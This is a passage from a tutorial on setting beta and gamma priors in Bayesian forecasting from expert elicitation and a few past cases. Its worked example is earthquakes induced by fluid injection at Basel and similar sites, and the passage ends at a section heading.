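# Choosing beta and gamma priors from expert judgement and a few past cases

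## What a prior does when there are few data

Bayesian statistics is a method for learning about an unknown quantity from data. The quantity might be the share of patients who respond to a drug, the failure rate of a pump, or the yearly rate of earthquakes near a well into which an operator injects water. The analyst starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what people know about the quantity before seeing the new data, and combines it with the data to get a second distribution, the *posterior*. The prior usually hardly matters when data are plentiful, but it can determine the answer when they are few, as in the many forecasts about kinds of cases that people have met only a handful of times.

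Reliability engineers often have few failures to work from. *Specifying Prior Distributions in Reliability Applications* (Tian, Lewis-Beck and colleagues, 2022) describes 1,703 machines in service, six of which had a fractured bearing cage. The design specification allowed at most 10% of the cages to fail within 8,000 hours. A standard confidence interval for that fraction, based on the data alone, ran from 0.026 to 0.9999, which rules out almost nothing. A prior can add knowledge that engineers often have but the failure counts do not contain. For example, if a part wears out, its risk of failing rises with age, and experience with the same failure mechanism in the same material may narrow the possibilities further.

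### Bayes' rule and two updates

Besides the prior, the calculation needs a *likelihood*: how probable the observed data D are for each possible value of the unknown quantity θ. Bayes' rule combines the two:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / ∫ p(D | θ) p(θ) dθ

The denominator is the same for every θ and only rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. The posterior is therefore proportional to the prior times the likelihood.

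Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the share θ of injection sites that produce an earthquake people can feel. The forecaster's prior is Beta(2,8), a beta distribution with shape parameters 2 and 8. Its curve is proportional to θ(1−θ)⁷ and its mean is 0.2. Reports then show felt earthquakes at three of five new sites. The likelihood of three successes in five trials is proportional to θ³(1−θ)². Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives a curve proportional to θ⁴(1−θ)⁹, which is Beta(5,10), with a mean of one third. In general, y successes in n trials turn a Beta(a,b) prior into Beta(a+y, b+n−y).

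The new mean lies between the prior's 0.2 and the observed 0.6, and is closer to the prior. The five observations disagree with the prior, and they make the forecaster only slightly more certain, with the standard deviation falling from 0.121 to 0.118.

A gamma prior on a rate works similarly. Let λ be the number of damaging earthquakes per year at a site, with a gamma prior of shape 1 and rate 50 years, whose mean is 0.02 per year. The prior density is proportional to exp(−50λ). Suppose ten years pass without an event. If events arrive independently at a constant rate (the Poisson model), the probability of ten quiet years is exp(−10λ). Multiplying the two gives a density proportional to exp(−60λ), so the posterior is Gamma(1,60), with a mean of one event in 60 years. In general, k events in t years turn Gamma(a,b) into Gamma(a+k, b+t). The maximum likelihood estimate, the rate that makes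 the data most probable, would be zero here. That implies the event never happens, which ten quiet years are too few to support.

In both examples the posterior belongs to the same family as the prior. Statisticians call such a prior *conjugate* to the likelihood. Conjugate priors are convenient because updating them only requires adding counts.

### The beta and gamma distributions as imaginary observations

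A beta distribution can cover any interval from a lower limit l to an upper limit u. For a quantity x in that interval its density is

f(x) = (x − l)ᵃ⁻¹ (u − x)ᵇ⁻¹ / [B(a,b) (u − l)ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁻¹]

where B(a,b) is the constant that makes the total area one. The mean is l + (u − l) a/(a+b) and the variance is (u − l)² ab / [(a+b)²(a+b+1)]. With l = 0 and u = 1 this is the ordinary beta for a proportion. Stretched over the interval from 1 to 6, Beta(2,8) has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of about 0.6.

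The gamma distribution covers all positive numbers. In the form with shape a and rate b its density is

f(λ) = bᵃ λᵃ⁻¹ exp(−bλ) / Γ(a)

with mean a/b and variance a/b², where Γ(a) is again a constant that sets the area to one. Some books and programs use a scale, 1/b, in place of the rate, and a forecaster who confuses the two gets a very different prior.

The *hyperparameters* a and b, which fix a prior's shape or position, are easier to choose once they stand for something concrete. *Synthetic Priors* (Polson and Sokolov, 2026) takes up the statistician I. J. Good's 1950 proposal to treat every prior as the posterior from an imaginary past experiment. The match is exact for conjugate priors. Someone who expects about 10% of patients on placebo to respond, with the confidence that ten earlier patients would justify, sets a = 1 and b = 9. Gamma(1,50) likewise corresponds to one event in 50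 imaginary years.

The number of past cases a prior stands for depends on which prior you count from. *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* (2020) counts from Beta(0,0), the limiting case of minimum information, and allows fractions of an observation. On that count, Beta(2,8) stands for two successes and eight failures. Counted from the flat prior Beta(1,1), it stands for one success and seven failures. The difference is starker for rates. Gamma(1,50) stands for one event in 50 years if you count from zero, but for no events in 50 years if you count from a prior that is flat over every possible rate. An expert may react quite differently to the same curve depending on whether it is described as "one event in 50 years" or "50 years with no events".

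The parameters a and b can be read as counts of successes and failures only when the unknown is a proportion and the data are counts of trials. When an analyst uses a beta for some other quantity with physical limits, a and b still set its position and concentration, but the analyst has to multiply the prior and likelihood numerically by computer.

### How quickly the data take over

For a proportion with a Beta(a,b) prior, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed share. After n observations, the prior's weight is (a+b)/(a+b+n), so a+b acts as the size of an imaginary sample, called the *effective sample size*. Outside simple cases, this term needs a more careful definition. The table compares two forecasters who see the same data, with a success rate of 60%. One starts with the prior Beta(2,8) and the other with the flat prior Beta(1,1).

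| Data | Mean, starting from Beta(2,8) | Weight of that prior | Mean, starting from Beta(1,1) | Weight of that prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 100% | 0.500 | 100% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.333 | 67% | 0.571 | 29% |
| 30 of 50 | 0.533 | 17% | 0.596 | 4% |
| 300 of 500 | 0.592 | 2% | 0.600 | 0.4% |

After five observations the two still disagree about whether success is more likely than failure, but after 500 their estimates of the probability of success differ by less than one percentage point.

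The same pattern appears in real data. *Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses*, a chapter of the textbook *Bayes Rules*, describes people estimating the share of films that pass the Bechdel test, which checks whether two women in a film talk to each other about something besides a man. One group starts with the very optimistic prior Beta(14,1), which has a mean of 0.93. A member who sees six passes in 13 films ends with a mean of 0.71, while a member who sees 46 passes in 99 films ends with 0.53, although the pass rate is about 46% in both samples. Polson and Sokolov found that a modest prior also has little effect in a drug trial with many patients. Their prior added ten imaginary patients at each of two doses to a simulated trial of 300 patients. It moved the estimated response rates by at most 0.3 percentage points and made the uncertainty intervals 3 to 6% narrower.

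Even when n is large, the prior can still matter. As *Inferring the success parameter p of a binomial model from small samples* points out, a beta prior stops mattering only when the successes far exceed a and the failures far exceed b. After 500 trials without a success, the flat prior gives a posterior mean of 0.0020, Beta(½,½), another common choice for someone with no information, gives 0.0010, and Beta(2,8) gives 0.0039. All three are small, but the highest is almost four times the lowest, and that ratio matters to a forecaster of rare disasters. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, make a similar point about 75 trials, where most reasonable priors will do if there are 40 successes but the analyst has to choose with great care if all 75 are successes.

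### Four places to get a prior

Some analysts want a prior that adds as little information as possible. The simplest is a *flat* prior, which gives every value the same density. A *reference* prior is more principled. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009), in *The formal definition of reference priors*, describe it as least informative in a precise information-theoretic sense, so that conclusions depend only on the assumed model and the data. Such priors also have a practical appeal. Tian and colleagues report that in many reliability problems analysts need a prior they can easily defend to others. A default is easy to defend because nobody tailored it to the case.

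But a flat prior also favours some values. A flat prior on the yearly probability of an earthquake gives 90% probability to values above 0.1, which correspond to more than one earthquake a decade on average. A prior that is flat for the probability is also not flat for the time between events. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns drug companies about such unintended effects in its draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), and adds that no single way of expressing a lack of information is universally preferred. Reference priors avoid the dependence on scale, but they may not look neutral. *Learning Approximately Objective Priors* (2017) notes that, for a proportion, the density of the Jeffreys prior, a standard objective choice, increases without limit near 0 and 1. This prior is the Beta(½,½) from the example with 500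 failures.

Even a sample of thousands can be too few data for a flat prior if the effect is small. Gelman and colleagues reanalysed a survey of about 3,000 people from which a published paper had concluded that beautiful parents have more daughters. The proportion of girls was 8 percentage points higher among the children of the most attractive parents, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Under a flat prior, the probability that such parents are more likely to have girls is 99.2%. But the human sex ratio is very stable, and known differences between groups are around half a point or less. A prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 points shrinks the estimate from 8 points to 0.2, give or take 0.5.

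The prior that produced the 0.2 is *weakly informative*, meaning that it uses general knowledge to exclude absurd values but does little to favour any of the rest. Gelman (2010), in *Bayes, Jeffreys, Prior Distributions and the Philosophy of Statistics*, came to favour such priors after finding that seemingly noninformative ones could have strong and undesirable consequences. When data are sparse, "unphysical" values can dominate the posterior unless the prior rules them out. The drawback is that a weakly informative prior deliberately omits some of what specialists know about the case, and with only five observations, specialist knowledge may be most of the information available.

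A *subjective* prior is meant to include all the available information. The analyst asks experts what they believe and turns the answers into a distribution, ideally one on which the experts would be willing to bet. Critics object that such priors are arbitrary, since two experts can start from different curves and reach different conclusions from the same data. *Role and meaning of subjective probability* argues that this objection confuses *subjective* with *arbitrary*. An expert's distribution depends on what that expert knows, but the expert is not free to pick any curve and must be able to give reasons for the choice. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, adds that conventional statistics also relies on prior judgement. To plan the size of a trial, statisticians guess the event rate among untreated patients and the effect of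 the drug, and they enter those guesses as single numbers without any uncertainty. Writing the same judgement down as a prior lets others challenge it. *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015) proposes dropping the labels *subjective* and *objective* and asking instead about qualities such as transparency, impartiality and correspondence to observable reality.

*Discussion of "Objective Priors"* (2011) makes a more practical complaint, that useful elicitation from experts works only in small textbook models with very few parameters. This may well be right about complicated models, but a single beta or gamma distribution has only two hyperparameters, few enough for elicitation to be feasible.

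The last option is to estimate the prior's hyperparameters from past cases, such as earlier sites, trials or plants, so that others can check the records behind it. The FDA gives the example of Rebyota, a treatment against recurrent *C. difficile* infection of the gut. The main analysis of the drug's final-stage trial included data from an earlier trial of the same product, and the FDA approved it in 2022. However, past cases may differ from the new one in ways that matter. When companies wanted to use results from adults in trials of two diabetes drugs in children, the agency's reviewers first had to judge whether the disease works similarly in both groups. They concluded that it does, despite differences in how it progresses. They could not have calculated that from the adult data, so a prior fitted to past cases still contains expert judgement, if only about which cases to use.

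None of the four priors is neutral when there are few data. A flat prior is hard to justify when specialists know a good deal about the quantity, but it is still useful as a comparison that shows how much the answer depends on the prior.

### Uncertainty that data can reduce, and chance

Even a perfect prior would not make forecasts certain. In the earthquake example the posterior for the yearly rate was Gamma(1,60). A forecast of the number of events in the next t years has two sources of spread, and for a Gamma(a,b) distribution the variance of that number splits into two terms:

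at/b + at²/b²

The first term is the variance due to chance, which would remain even if the forecaster knew the rate exactly. The second comes from uncertainty about the rate, which more data can reduce. Over the next ten years the terms are 0.167 and 0.028, so chance accounts for most of the variance. If another 540 years of records contained nine events, the posterior would be Gamma(10,600), with the same mean. The first term would stay at 0.167 and the second would fall to 0.003.

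The ratio of the second term to the first is t/b, so uncertainty about the rate matters more the longer the forecast period. With Gamma(1,60), the two terms are equal over 60 years. A forecaster who uses a single best estimate of the rate omits the second term and will be overconfident, especially about the distant future.

The same is true of proportions. In an exercise in *Continuous distributions for a population proportion*, 31 of 35 students prefer to treat "data" as a singular noun, and the posterior is Beta(34,5). The 95% prediction interval for the number who prefer the singular in a second sample of 35 students is 24 to 35. Slightly more than half of the predictive variance comes from chance in which students are sampled, and it would remain even if someone had already asked every student on campus.

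A prior based on past cases also has some width because the cases really do differ. Some sites have higher earthquake rates than others, and longer records from the old sites give more precise estimates of those differences but don't remove them. Even with complete records from the old sites, the prior would keep some width, because only data from the new site can show where its rate falls in the range.

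## Defining the unknown quantities and choosing the past cases

Before choosing a distribution, a forecaster has to decide exactly what to forecast. "How many earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more will follow if we inject 12,000 cubic metres of water over six days?" can be answered with a number, whereas "Will injecting water here cause earthquakes?" is too vague. The precise question also helps to identify the unknown quantities that need a prior. Those quantities limit which past cases are useful, because an earlier injection can inform the prior only if its records contain information about the same quantities.

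The main example comes from *Hierarchical Bayesian modeling of fluid-induced seismicity* (Broccardo, Mignan and colleagues, 2017), which tests its method on a geothermal project in the Swiss city of Basel. In such projects, operators pump water at high pressure into hot, deep rock to open cracks, so that water can later carry heat to the surface. The pumping, called *stimulation*, also causes earthquakes. People feel few of them, but the Basel project ended because of the risk to the city's buildings.

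### A rate formula with three unknowns

Broccardo and colleagues assume that earthquakes arrive at random, as in the Poisson model, but at a rate that changes with the pumping. The expected number per day at time t is

λ(t) = 10^(a_fb − b·m₀) × V̇(t) during injection

λ(t) = 10^(a_fb − b·m₀) × V̇(tₛ) × exp(−(t − tₛ)/τ) afterwards

Here V̇ is the flow rate in cubic metres per day and tₛ is the time when injection stops. The formula counts only earthquakes of at least magnitude m₀, the smallest size that the local instruments record completely. The operator plans the flow rate, so the three unknowns are a_fb, b and τ.

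The *activation feedback* a_fb measures how strongly the rock responds to each cubic metre of water. The expected number of earthquakes of magnitude 0 or more per cubic metre is 10^a_fb, so adding one to a_fb multiplies that number by ten. In the formula, the number of earthquakes during injection is proportional to the volume injected, which van der Elst (2016) verified. Some researchers call the same quantity the seismogenic index and explain it by the way water pressure deforms porous rock. Broccardo and colleagues use it as a purely statistical parameter, because other physical explanations would produce the same formula.

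The *earthquake size ratio* b measures how quickly earthquakes become rarer as they get larger. If b is 1, earthquakes become ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. If b is 1.58, they become 38 times rarer, and if b is 0.77, only about six times rarer.

The *relaxation time* τ is the number of days the earthquake rate takes to fall to 37% of its value at the end of injection. *Static behaviour of induced seismicity* (2015), an earlier analysis of the Basel data, treats τ as the average time constant of a diffusion process.

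The Basel data illustrate the formula. According to the injection record in the software package *rseismTLS* (Mignan, 2020), the operator injected 11,627 cubic metres between 2 and 8 December 2006 and was pumping about 2,604 cubic metres a day at the end. The values fitted to Basel are a_fb = 0.10, b = 1.58 and τ = 1.12 days, with m₀ = 0.8. Multiplying the injected volume by 10^(0.10 − 1.58 × 0.8), or 0.0686, gives about 800 earthquakes of magnitude 0.8 or more during the injection. Multiplying the final pumping rate by the same factor gives 178 earthquakes a day, so another 178 × 1.12, or about 200, follow after pumping stops. Setting m₀ to 2 gives about 13 earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more in total.

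### Eight stimulations from six experiments

Mignan, Broccardo and colleagues (2017), in *Induced seismicity closed-form traffic light system for actuarial decision-making*, fitted this formula to six injection experiments. They split two into separate stimulations, each with its own tail of later earthquakes, which gave eight sets of maximum likelihood estimates. They also checked how well the formula described the earthquakes' timing in each case.

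| Stimulation | Purpose of the well | m₀ | b | a_fb | τ (days) | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel, Switzerland, 2006 | Geothermal | 0.8 | 1.58 | 0.10 | 1.12 | Good |
| Garvin, Oklahoma, 2011 | Fracking at an oil field | 1.0 | 0.77 | −1.35 | 0.28 | Good |
| KTB, Germany, 1994, first | Research borehole | −1.5 | 0.98 | −1.35 | 0.03 (unreliable) | Fair |
| KTB, Germany, 1994, second | Research borehole | −1.4 | 0.87 | −1.65 | 0.22 | Good |
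| Paradox Valley, Colorado, 1994 | Brine disposal | 0.6 | 1.08 | −2.40 | 14.13 | Fair |
| Newberry, Oregon, 2012 | Geothermal | 0.2 | 0.80 | −2.80 | 12.59 | Fair |
| Newberry, Oregon, 2014, first | Geothermal | 0.0 | 0.98 | −1.60 | 3.55 | Poor |
| Newberry, Oregon, 2014, second | Geothermal | 0.2 | 1.05 | −1.60 | 3.16 | Fair |

The lowest and highest estimates of a_fb differ by 2.9, which corresponds to an 800-fold difference in the number of earthquakes of magnitude 0 or more per cubic metre. If the rock under Basel had responded like the rock at Paradox Valley, the same injection would have caused 1.3 earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more instead of 13, and three quarters of them would have come after the pumps stopped.

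### The 2017 prior and the Basel forecast

Broccardo and colleagues gave a_fb and b beta distributions, each scaled to lie between a lower and an upper limit, and gave τ a gamma distribution. They recommend setting the limits from expert opinion and physical principles. They chose the remaining hyperparameters to fit the estimates from the six experiments. They used a subjective prior because they had only a few past events and no measurements from the site before each project began. The prior treats the three parameters as independent, although a_fb and b were strongly correlated once the Basel data were included.

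*A Bayesian hierarchical framework for induced seismicity hazard* (Broccardo, Mignan and colleagues, 2018) calls this model hierarchical, but it fits the hyperparameters once and then keeps them fixed. Statisticians usually call that *empirical Bayes*, and reserve *hierarchical* for models in which the hyperparameters are uncertain too. The paper reports using maximum likelihood throughout, whereas Mignan's later code, *R/forecast.R*, uses it only for the gamma distribution and fits the two betas by matching the mean and variance of the estimates.

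Broccardo and colleagues replayed the Basel sequence as if it were happening live. At each step they updated the prior with the earthquakes recorded so far, then forecast the number of earthquakes in the next four hours and the size of the largest, assuming they knew the planned flow rate. They calculated these forecasts by averaging the Poisson probabilities over the whole posterior.

As data came in, uncertainty about a_fb shrank soon after injection began, while the distribution of b kept changing until injection ended. The estimate of τ did not change during injection, because τ affects only what happens afterwards. A forecast of the tail made when injection stopped would therefore have depended almost entirely on the prior for τ. With the final Basel rate of 178 earthquakes a day, a τ of 0.22 days implies about 40 more earthquakes of magnitude 0.8 or above, and a τ of 14.13 days implies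 about 2,500. This matters for safety because at several sites the largest earthquake came after injection had ended.

Broccardo and colleagues concluded that the model accurately predicted both the number of earthquakes and the largest magnitude over such short periods. Mignan later reran the count forecasts on an artificial copy of the Basel sequence, generated at random from the rate formula. When the forecasts used only the most probable parameter values, 59 of 71 four-hour counts fell inside the 90% interval. With the full posterior, 62 did. About 64 should have, so the second result is well within the range of chance. But because the artificial earthquakes came from the formula, this test can't show whether real ones follow it.

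The Basel forecast was also easier than a real one would have been. Basel was one of the six experiments behind the prior, so a fair test would require recalculating the prior without it. Of the other five, only KTB and Paradox Valley had taken place by December 2006.

### Which cases are of the same kind

When we use past cases in a prior, we assume that the new case is *exchangeable* with them, meaning that we don't know anything in advance that suggests which will have the higher value. Formally, the joint distribution p(θ₁, …, θₙ) of the unknown values stays the same however we relabel the cases. Exchangeable cases can still differ greatly, as long as nobody could have predicted the direction of the differences.

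The exchangeability assumption matters because Bruno de Finetti proved that if a sequence of exchangeable cases could continue indefinitely, the cases behave like independent draws from a single unknown distribution. A prior fitted to past cases is an estimate of that distribution.

A forecaster can check the assumption by describing the sites to a geologist without giving the estimates, then asking which will respond most strongly to injection. If the geologist has good grounds for an answer, the sites are not exchangeable. The list in the table would probably fail, because it mixes geothermal wells in hot rock with a fracked oil field and a brine disposal well, and contains pairs of stimulations that anyone would expect to resemble each other.

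One remedy is to keep only the cases most like the new one, but with so few cases this discards much of the evidence. A forecaster at Basel who accepted only other geothermal projects from this list would be left with just Newberry.

Another is to include the known difference in the model. Let xᵢ be some feature of site i, such as the stress in the surrounding rock, which Mignan and colleagues mention as a possible explanation for regional differences in a_fb. The model is then

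a_fb,ᵢ = α + βxᵢ + eᵢ

where α and β are unknown constants and eᵢ is whatever the feature does not explain. Now only the leftover parts eᵢ have to be exchangeable. Six experiments can barely support one such feature, and the estimate of β will be very uncertain. Fracking offers many more wells to learn from. Verdon (2023) compared how often it causes earthquakes in different North American shale formations, so that geological differences could inform estimates for new ones.

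When the cases fall into natural groups, a forecaster can use a two-level model. If stimulations are grouped by site, for example, the forecaster assumes that stimulations are exchangeable within a site and that sites are exchangeable with one another. Each estimate is then the sum of an overall average, a deviation for the site and a deviation for the stimulation. The forecaster needs enough repeated stimulations to tell the two kinds of deviation apart.

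### Whether two stimulations at one site count as one case or two

The two Newberry stimulations of 2014 have the same a_fb and nearly the same b and τ, so counting them separately makes the sites look more alike than they are. With all eight rows, the average a_fb is −1.58 and the standard deviation is 0.85. If we average the two KTB rows and the two 2014 Newberry rows, so that each experiment counts once, the average is almost unchanged at −1.59 but the standard deviation rises to 1.00. A difference of one standard deviation then means a tenfold change in the number of earthquakes instead of a sevenfold one. Broccardo and colleagues plotted six estimates behind their prior, one for each experiment.

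But stimulations at the same site don't always resemble each other. Newberry's a_fb rose by 1.2 between 2012 and 2014, a 16-fold increase in earthquakes per cubic metre. *Induced seismicity risk analysis of the hydraulic stimulation of a geothermal well* (Broccardo, Mignan and colleagues, 2020) lists 13 stimulations, compiled for a planned project in Iceland. The four at Soultz in France have a_fb values from −3.8 to −0.5, a wider range than across all six experiments of 2017. Earlier injections may also alter the rock. Shapiro and Dinske, in *On stress drop, cohesion and seismogenic index of fluid-induced seismicity*, note that long-term operations can change how the rock responds to each unit of fluid.

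A reasonable default is to count stimulations from one continuous experiment as one case, and to keep those separated by years as distinct members of a group. The same researchers have not counted cases consistently. Newberry has three rows in the 2017 table and two in the 2020 list, while Mignan's 2021 paper, *Induced Seismicity Completeness Analysis for Improved Data Mining*, counts Newberry once among 16 stimulations and Soultz five times.

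These choices affect the forecast. The 2020 list weights every stimulation equally, so Soultz counts for 4 of the 13. The list's average a_fb is −2.18, compared with −1.59 for the six experiments, which means about a quarter as many earthquakes of magnitude 0 or more per cubic metre. The standard deviation is also larger, at 1.29. Both lists are defensible, and a forecaster could reasonably report forecasts from both.

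### Doubtful and conflicting estimates

In their table, Mignan and colleagues marked the τ of 0.03 days for the first KTB stimulation as unreliable. The second stimulation probably hid part of the first one's tail, which would make τ look too short. Removing this value raises the average τ only from 4.4 to 5.0 days, but it raises the geometric mean, which gives more weight to very small values, from 1.2 to 2.0 days. A gamma distribution fitted by maximum likelihood depends on both averages, so this one value has a large effect on the fit.

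It is better to drop only the τ than the whole row, because the row's estimates of a_fb and b are still usable, and then to check how much the forecast changes when the τ is put back. Mignan and colleagues did something similar when they compared formulas for the tail using the other seven stimulations. The exponential described five of them best. A slightly different curve did better for the other two, Paradox Valley and the second Newberry stimulation of 2014.

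The two 2017 papers also report slightly different ranges for the same six experiments:

| Parameter | Estimates in Mignan and colleagues | Range in Broccardo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| b | 0.77 to 1.58 | 0.77 to 1.6 |
| a_fb | −2.80 to 0.10 | −2.4 to 0.1 |
| τ (days) | 0.03 to 14.13 | 0.02 to 13.7 |

The difference in b is due to rounding. The differences in τ probably come from the fitting. Mignan and colleagues fitted the rate to counts of earthquakes in successive intervals and estimated b separately, whereas Broccardo and colleagues used the time and magnitude of every earthquake and estimated all three parameters together. Broccardo and colleagues' lower limit for τ, 0.02 days, suggests that they kept the doubtful KTB value, or one like it. The lowest a_fb, −2.4, is harder to explain. It matches the value for Paradox Valley, so the estimate for Newberry in 2012 either rose by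 at least 0.4 or was left out of the set.

There are smaller discrepancies too. Mignan and colleagues give a range for τ of 0.2 to 20 days in their text, but no estimate in their table exceeds 14.13. In the 2020 list, the row labelled as the first Newberry stimulation of 2014 contains the values for 2012. An error like this matters here because each row is a large share of the evidence. It is safer to trace each estimate back to its original source and fit the prior to those estimates than to fit it to a published range.

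Even correct estimates may not be strictly comparable. The instruments at KTB recorded earthquakes down to magnitude −1.5, but the Garvin record is complete only from magnitude 1.0. Mignan's 2021 analysis found that b depends on the cut-off magnitude, and that different methods of choosing the cut-off give different answers. An error in b carries over to a_fb, because the analyst has to extrapolate to magnitude 0 to estimate a_fb. At KTB, an error of 0.1 in b shifts a_fb by 0.15.

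### Selection bias

Mignan and colleagues chose their six experiments because the data were public. They acknowledge that this biased the selection, since all six involved high pressures and flow rates and caused many earthquakes. Most injection wells in the United States cause no earthquakes that people can feel. In fracking, a_fb can be as low as −9.25, which means one earthquake of magnitude 0 or more for every 1.8 billion cubic metres injected. The fracked well in the table, Garvin, has an a_fb of −1.35, so knowing that a new project involves fracking does little to narrow the range of plausible a_fb values.

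The six experiments are a reasonable starting point for forecasting another high-pressure geothermal project, where earthquakes are common, but a prior based on them would predict far too many earthquakes for an ordinary disposal well. A forecaster should therefore write down the rule for which cases qualify before looking at their estimates, and that rule should not depend on how many earthquakes a site produced.

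Quiet sites are easy to leave out because their maximum likelihood estimate of a_fb is minus infinity, but they still carry information. Suppose an operator injects 10,000 cubic metres, the instruments record no earthquake of magnitude 2 or more, and b is 1. Ignoring the tail, the expected number of such earthquakes is 10^(a_fb − 2) × 10,000, or 10^(a_fb + 2). The probability of seeing none falls below 5% once the expected number exceeds 3, which happens when a_fb is above about −1.5. This site is therefore strong evidence against a response like Basel's. To use it, the analyst has to put the count of zero into the likelihood, since there is no finite estimate to add to the table.

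A biased selection of past cases is hardest to correct when it influences the limits of a beta distribution, because a beta prior gives zero probability to anything outside its limits, and no amount of new data can change that. The default limits in Mignan's code are −5 and 1 for a_fb and 0.5 and 2 for b. They comfortably contain all eight stimulations in the table, but they exclude the fracking value of −9.25 and one of the Soultz stimulations, which has a b of 2.2.

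## Asking experts for limits and likely ranges

Six past experiments don't show which values are physically impossible, and a geologist who knows the rock at a new site may have good reason to expect a stronger or weaker response than average. *Elicitation* is a structured procedure for turning such expert knowledge into a probability distribution. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, describe it as the work of an expert who knows the subject and an analyst who asks the questions and turns the answers into a distribution. They add that few analysts use it routinely, partly because the software is awkward and convincing success stories are scarce.

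### From choosing the experts to recording their answers

The analyst first writes down the exact quantity, with its units and conditions, and then looks for people who know about it. Most common protocols recommend four to ten experts, because larger groups are hard to manage (Morgan, Wason and colleagues, 2025, *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters*). For an injection project, the analyst might invite a seismologist, a reservoir engineer and someone who has run a stimulation elsewhere. The analyst should also ask about conflicts of interest, since an employee of the operator has reasons to hope for few earthquakes.

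Next, at a briefing, the experts practise expressing uncertainty as probabilities, ideally on a question from their own field, and receive a written summary of the evidence. Some researchers worry that such a summary makes the exercise feel like a test, so that experts repeat its numbers instead of giving their own views. Morgan and colleagues describe one team that addressed this by telling the experts it wanted their opinions and explaining why these might reasonably differ from the published results. When there are only a few past cases, the summary is worth the risk, because otherwise each expert may be thinking of a different two or three. The analyst should note which cases the experts already knew, since those cases can't later provide an independent test.

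Each expert then answers separately, preferably in conversation with the analyst. Morgan and colleagues report that experts who fill in a questionnaire without help quite often answer on the wrong scale. For a quantity like a_fb, where an increase of one unit means ten times as many earthquakes, that mistake could ruin the forecast.

The analyst fits a distribution to the answers and tells the expert what it implies, for example a one in ten chance that the tail of earthquakes has a τ of more than two weeks. If the expert finds that implausible, the two of them revise the answers together. *Proposal for a Five-Step Method to Elicit Expert Judgment* (Veen, Stoel and colleagues, 2017) has the expert accept or adjust the centre of the fitted curve first, and then its spread. The analyst records the wording of each question, the evidence shown, every answer before and after revision, and the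 reasons, so that a later reader can tell whether two experts disagreed about the rock or understood the question differently.

### Physical limits and probable ranges

"How high could it go?" is an ambiguous question. One expert will answer with a value that physics rules out, another with a value that would be surprising. The analyst therefore needs to ask two separate questions:

- Which values are impossible, and what rules them out?
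- Which range do you think has a 90% chance of containing the true value?

An expert's limits set the ends of a beta distribution, and the likely range helps to set its shape. Suppose the expert thinks there is a 90% chance that b lies between 0.8 and 1.5. An analyst who used those numbers as limits would rule out the values at Basel (1.58) and Garvin (0.77). The opposite mistake, treating physical limits as the ends of a 90% range, gives 10% probability to values that cannot occur.

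Some limits follow from definitions. A proportion lies between 0 and 1, and τ must be positive. Other limits need a physical argument, which isn't always available. For example, there is no physical lower limit for a_fb, because some rock may not respond at all. An expert's remark that they have "never seen anything below −4" describes experience, so it belongs in the probable range.

Experts can also disagree about a limit that certainly exists. The energy stored underground near the Groningen gas field in the Netherlands is finite, so there must be a largest possible earthquake, but experts at a 2022 workshop could not agree on its magnitude. Yue, Tawn and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating experts' belief in upper tail inference*, turned the workshop's conclusions into a distribution from 3.75 to 6.75. It gives a 27% probability that the maximum is below 4.25, 67.5% that it is below 4.75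 and 97% that it is below 5.75.

Yue and colleagues used this distribution as a ceiling on the maximum in one analysis and as a prior for the maximum itself in the other. With the ceiling, the estimate could fall below anything the experts had proposed, while the prior ruled out values below 3.75. The ceiling is the better choice if the experts never underestimate the maximum. If they sometimes do, the ceiling makes large earthquakes look too unlikely, whereas the prior may make them look too likely. Yue and colleagues leave the choice to the people who manage the risk.

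For a beta prior, it is practical to set generous limits, because new data can't correct limits that are too narrow. Setting them too wide does little harm, since the prior's shape can make values near the limits very unlikely.

### Asking about things the expert could observe

Hardly anyone has a feeling for the shape and rate of a gamma distribution. *Hybrid elicitation and quantile-parametrized likelihood* (Perepolkin, Goodrich and Sahlin, 2023) gives them as an example of parameters that are hard to interpret. Standard deviations are not much easier to judge, and Veen and colleagues cite experiments going back to 1939 in which people judged variability poorly. Questions about something the expert could observe are usually easier. The relaxation time τ has a plain meaning, so the analyst can ask about it directly. For a_fb, the analyst can ask how many earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more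 would follow an injection of 10,000 cubic metres.

The rule has exceptions. Morgan and colleagues mention experts who preferred to judge hazard ratios, which compare the rates of death or relapse under two treatments, even though survival probabilities are closer to what doctors see. An analyst can let the expert choose which quantity to judge, then convert the answer if needed.

One difficulty with asking about observable quantities is that different parameter values can lead to the same observation. Suppose the expert expects 3.2 earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more on average. This implies an a_fb of −1.5 if b is 1, but −0.5 if b is 1.5. Bockting and Bürkner (2025), in *elicito*, warn that experts' answers usually fit several priors equally well, and suggest showing the candidates to the expert or asking for more information. Here, it is enough to also ask how many earthquakes of magnitude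 1 or more the expert expects, since the answer would be about 32 if b is 1 and 100 if b is 1.5.

The other difficulty is that a range for a future count reflects both chance and the expert's ignorance of the average. An expert who knew that the average was exactly 10 earthquakes per injection should still see about a 92% chance that the next injection will produce between 5 and 15. An analyst who took 5 to 15 as the range for the average would mistake chance for ignorance and make the prior too wide. Perepolkin and colleagues point out that a prediction of a future count is also hard to update, because new data reduce only the ignorance.

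One remedy is to ask about the average over a hundred imagined repetitions of the same injection, where chance variation nearly cancels out. Another is to subtract the variance due to chance from the variance of the expert's predictions. If the predictions have a mean of 10 and a variance of 20, chance accounts for 10 of the variance under the Poisson model. The remaining 10, equivalent to a standard deviation of 3.2, is uncertainty about the average. This works only if the expert allowed correctly for chance, and people are poor judges of variability.

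Perepolkin and colleagues propose a hybrid method in which the expert first describes how outcomes vary by chance, for example by naming a count that a quarter of injections would stay below. The analyst then gauges the expert's uncertainty about that share by asking whether it could be as low as 15% or as high as 40%.

### Four ways to put the question

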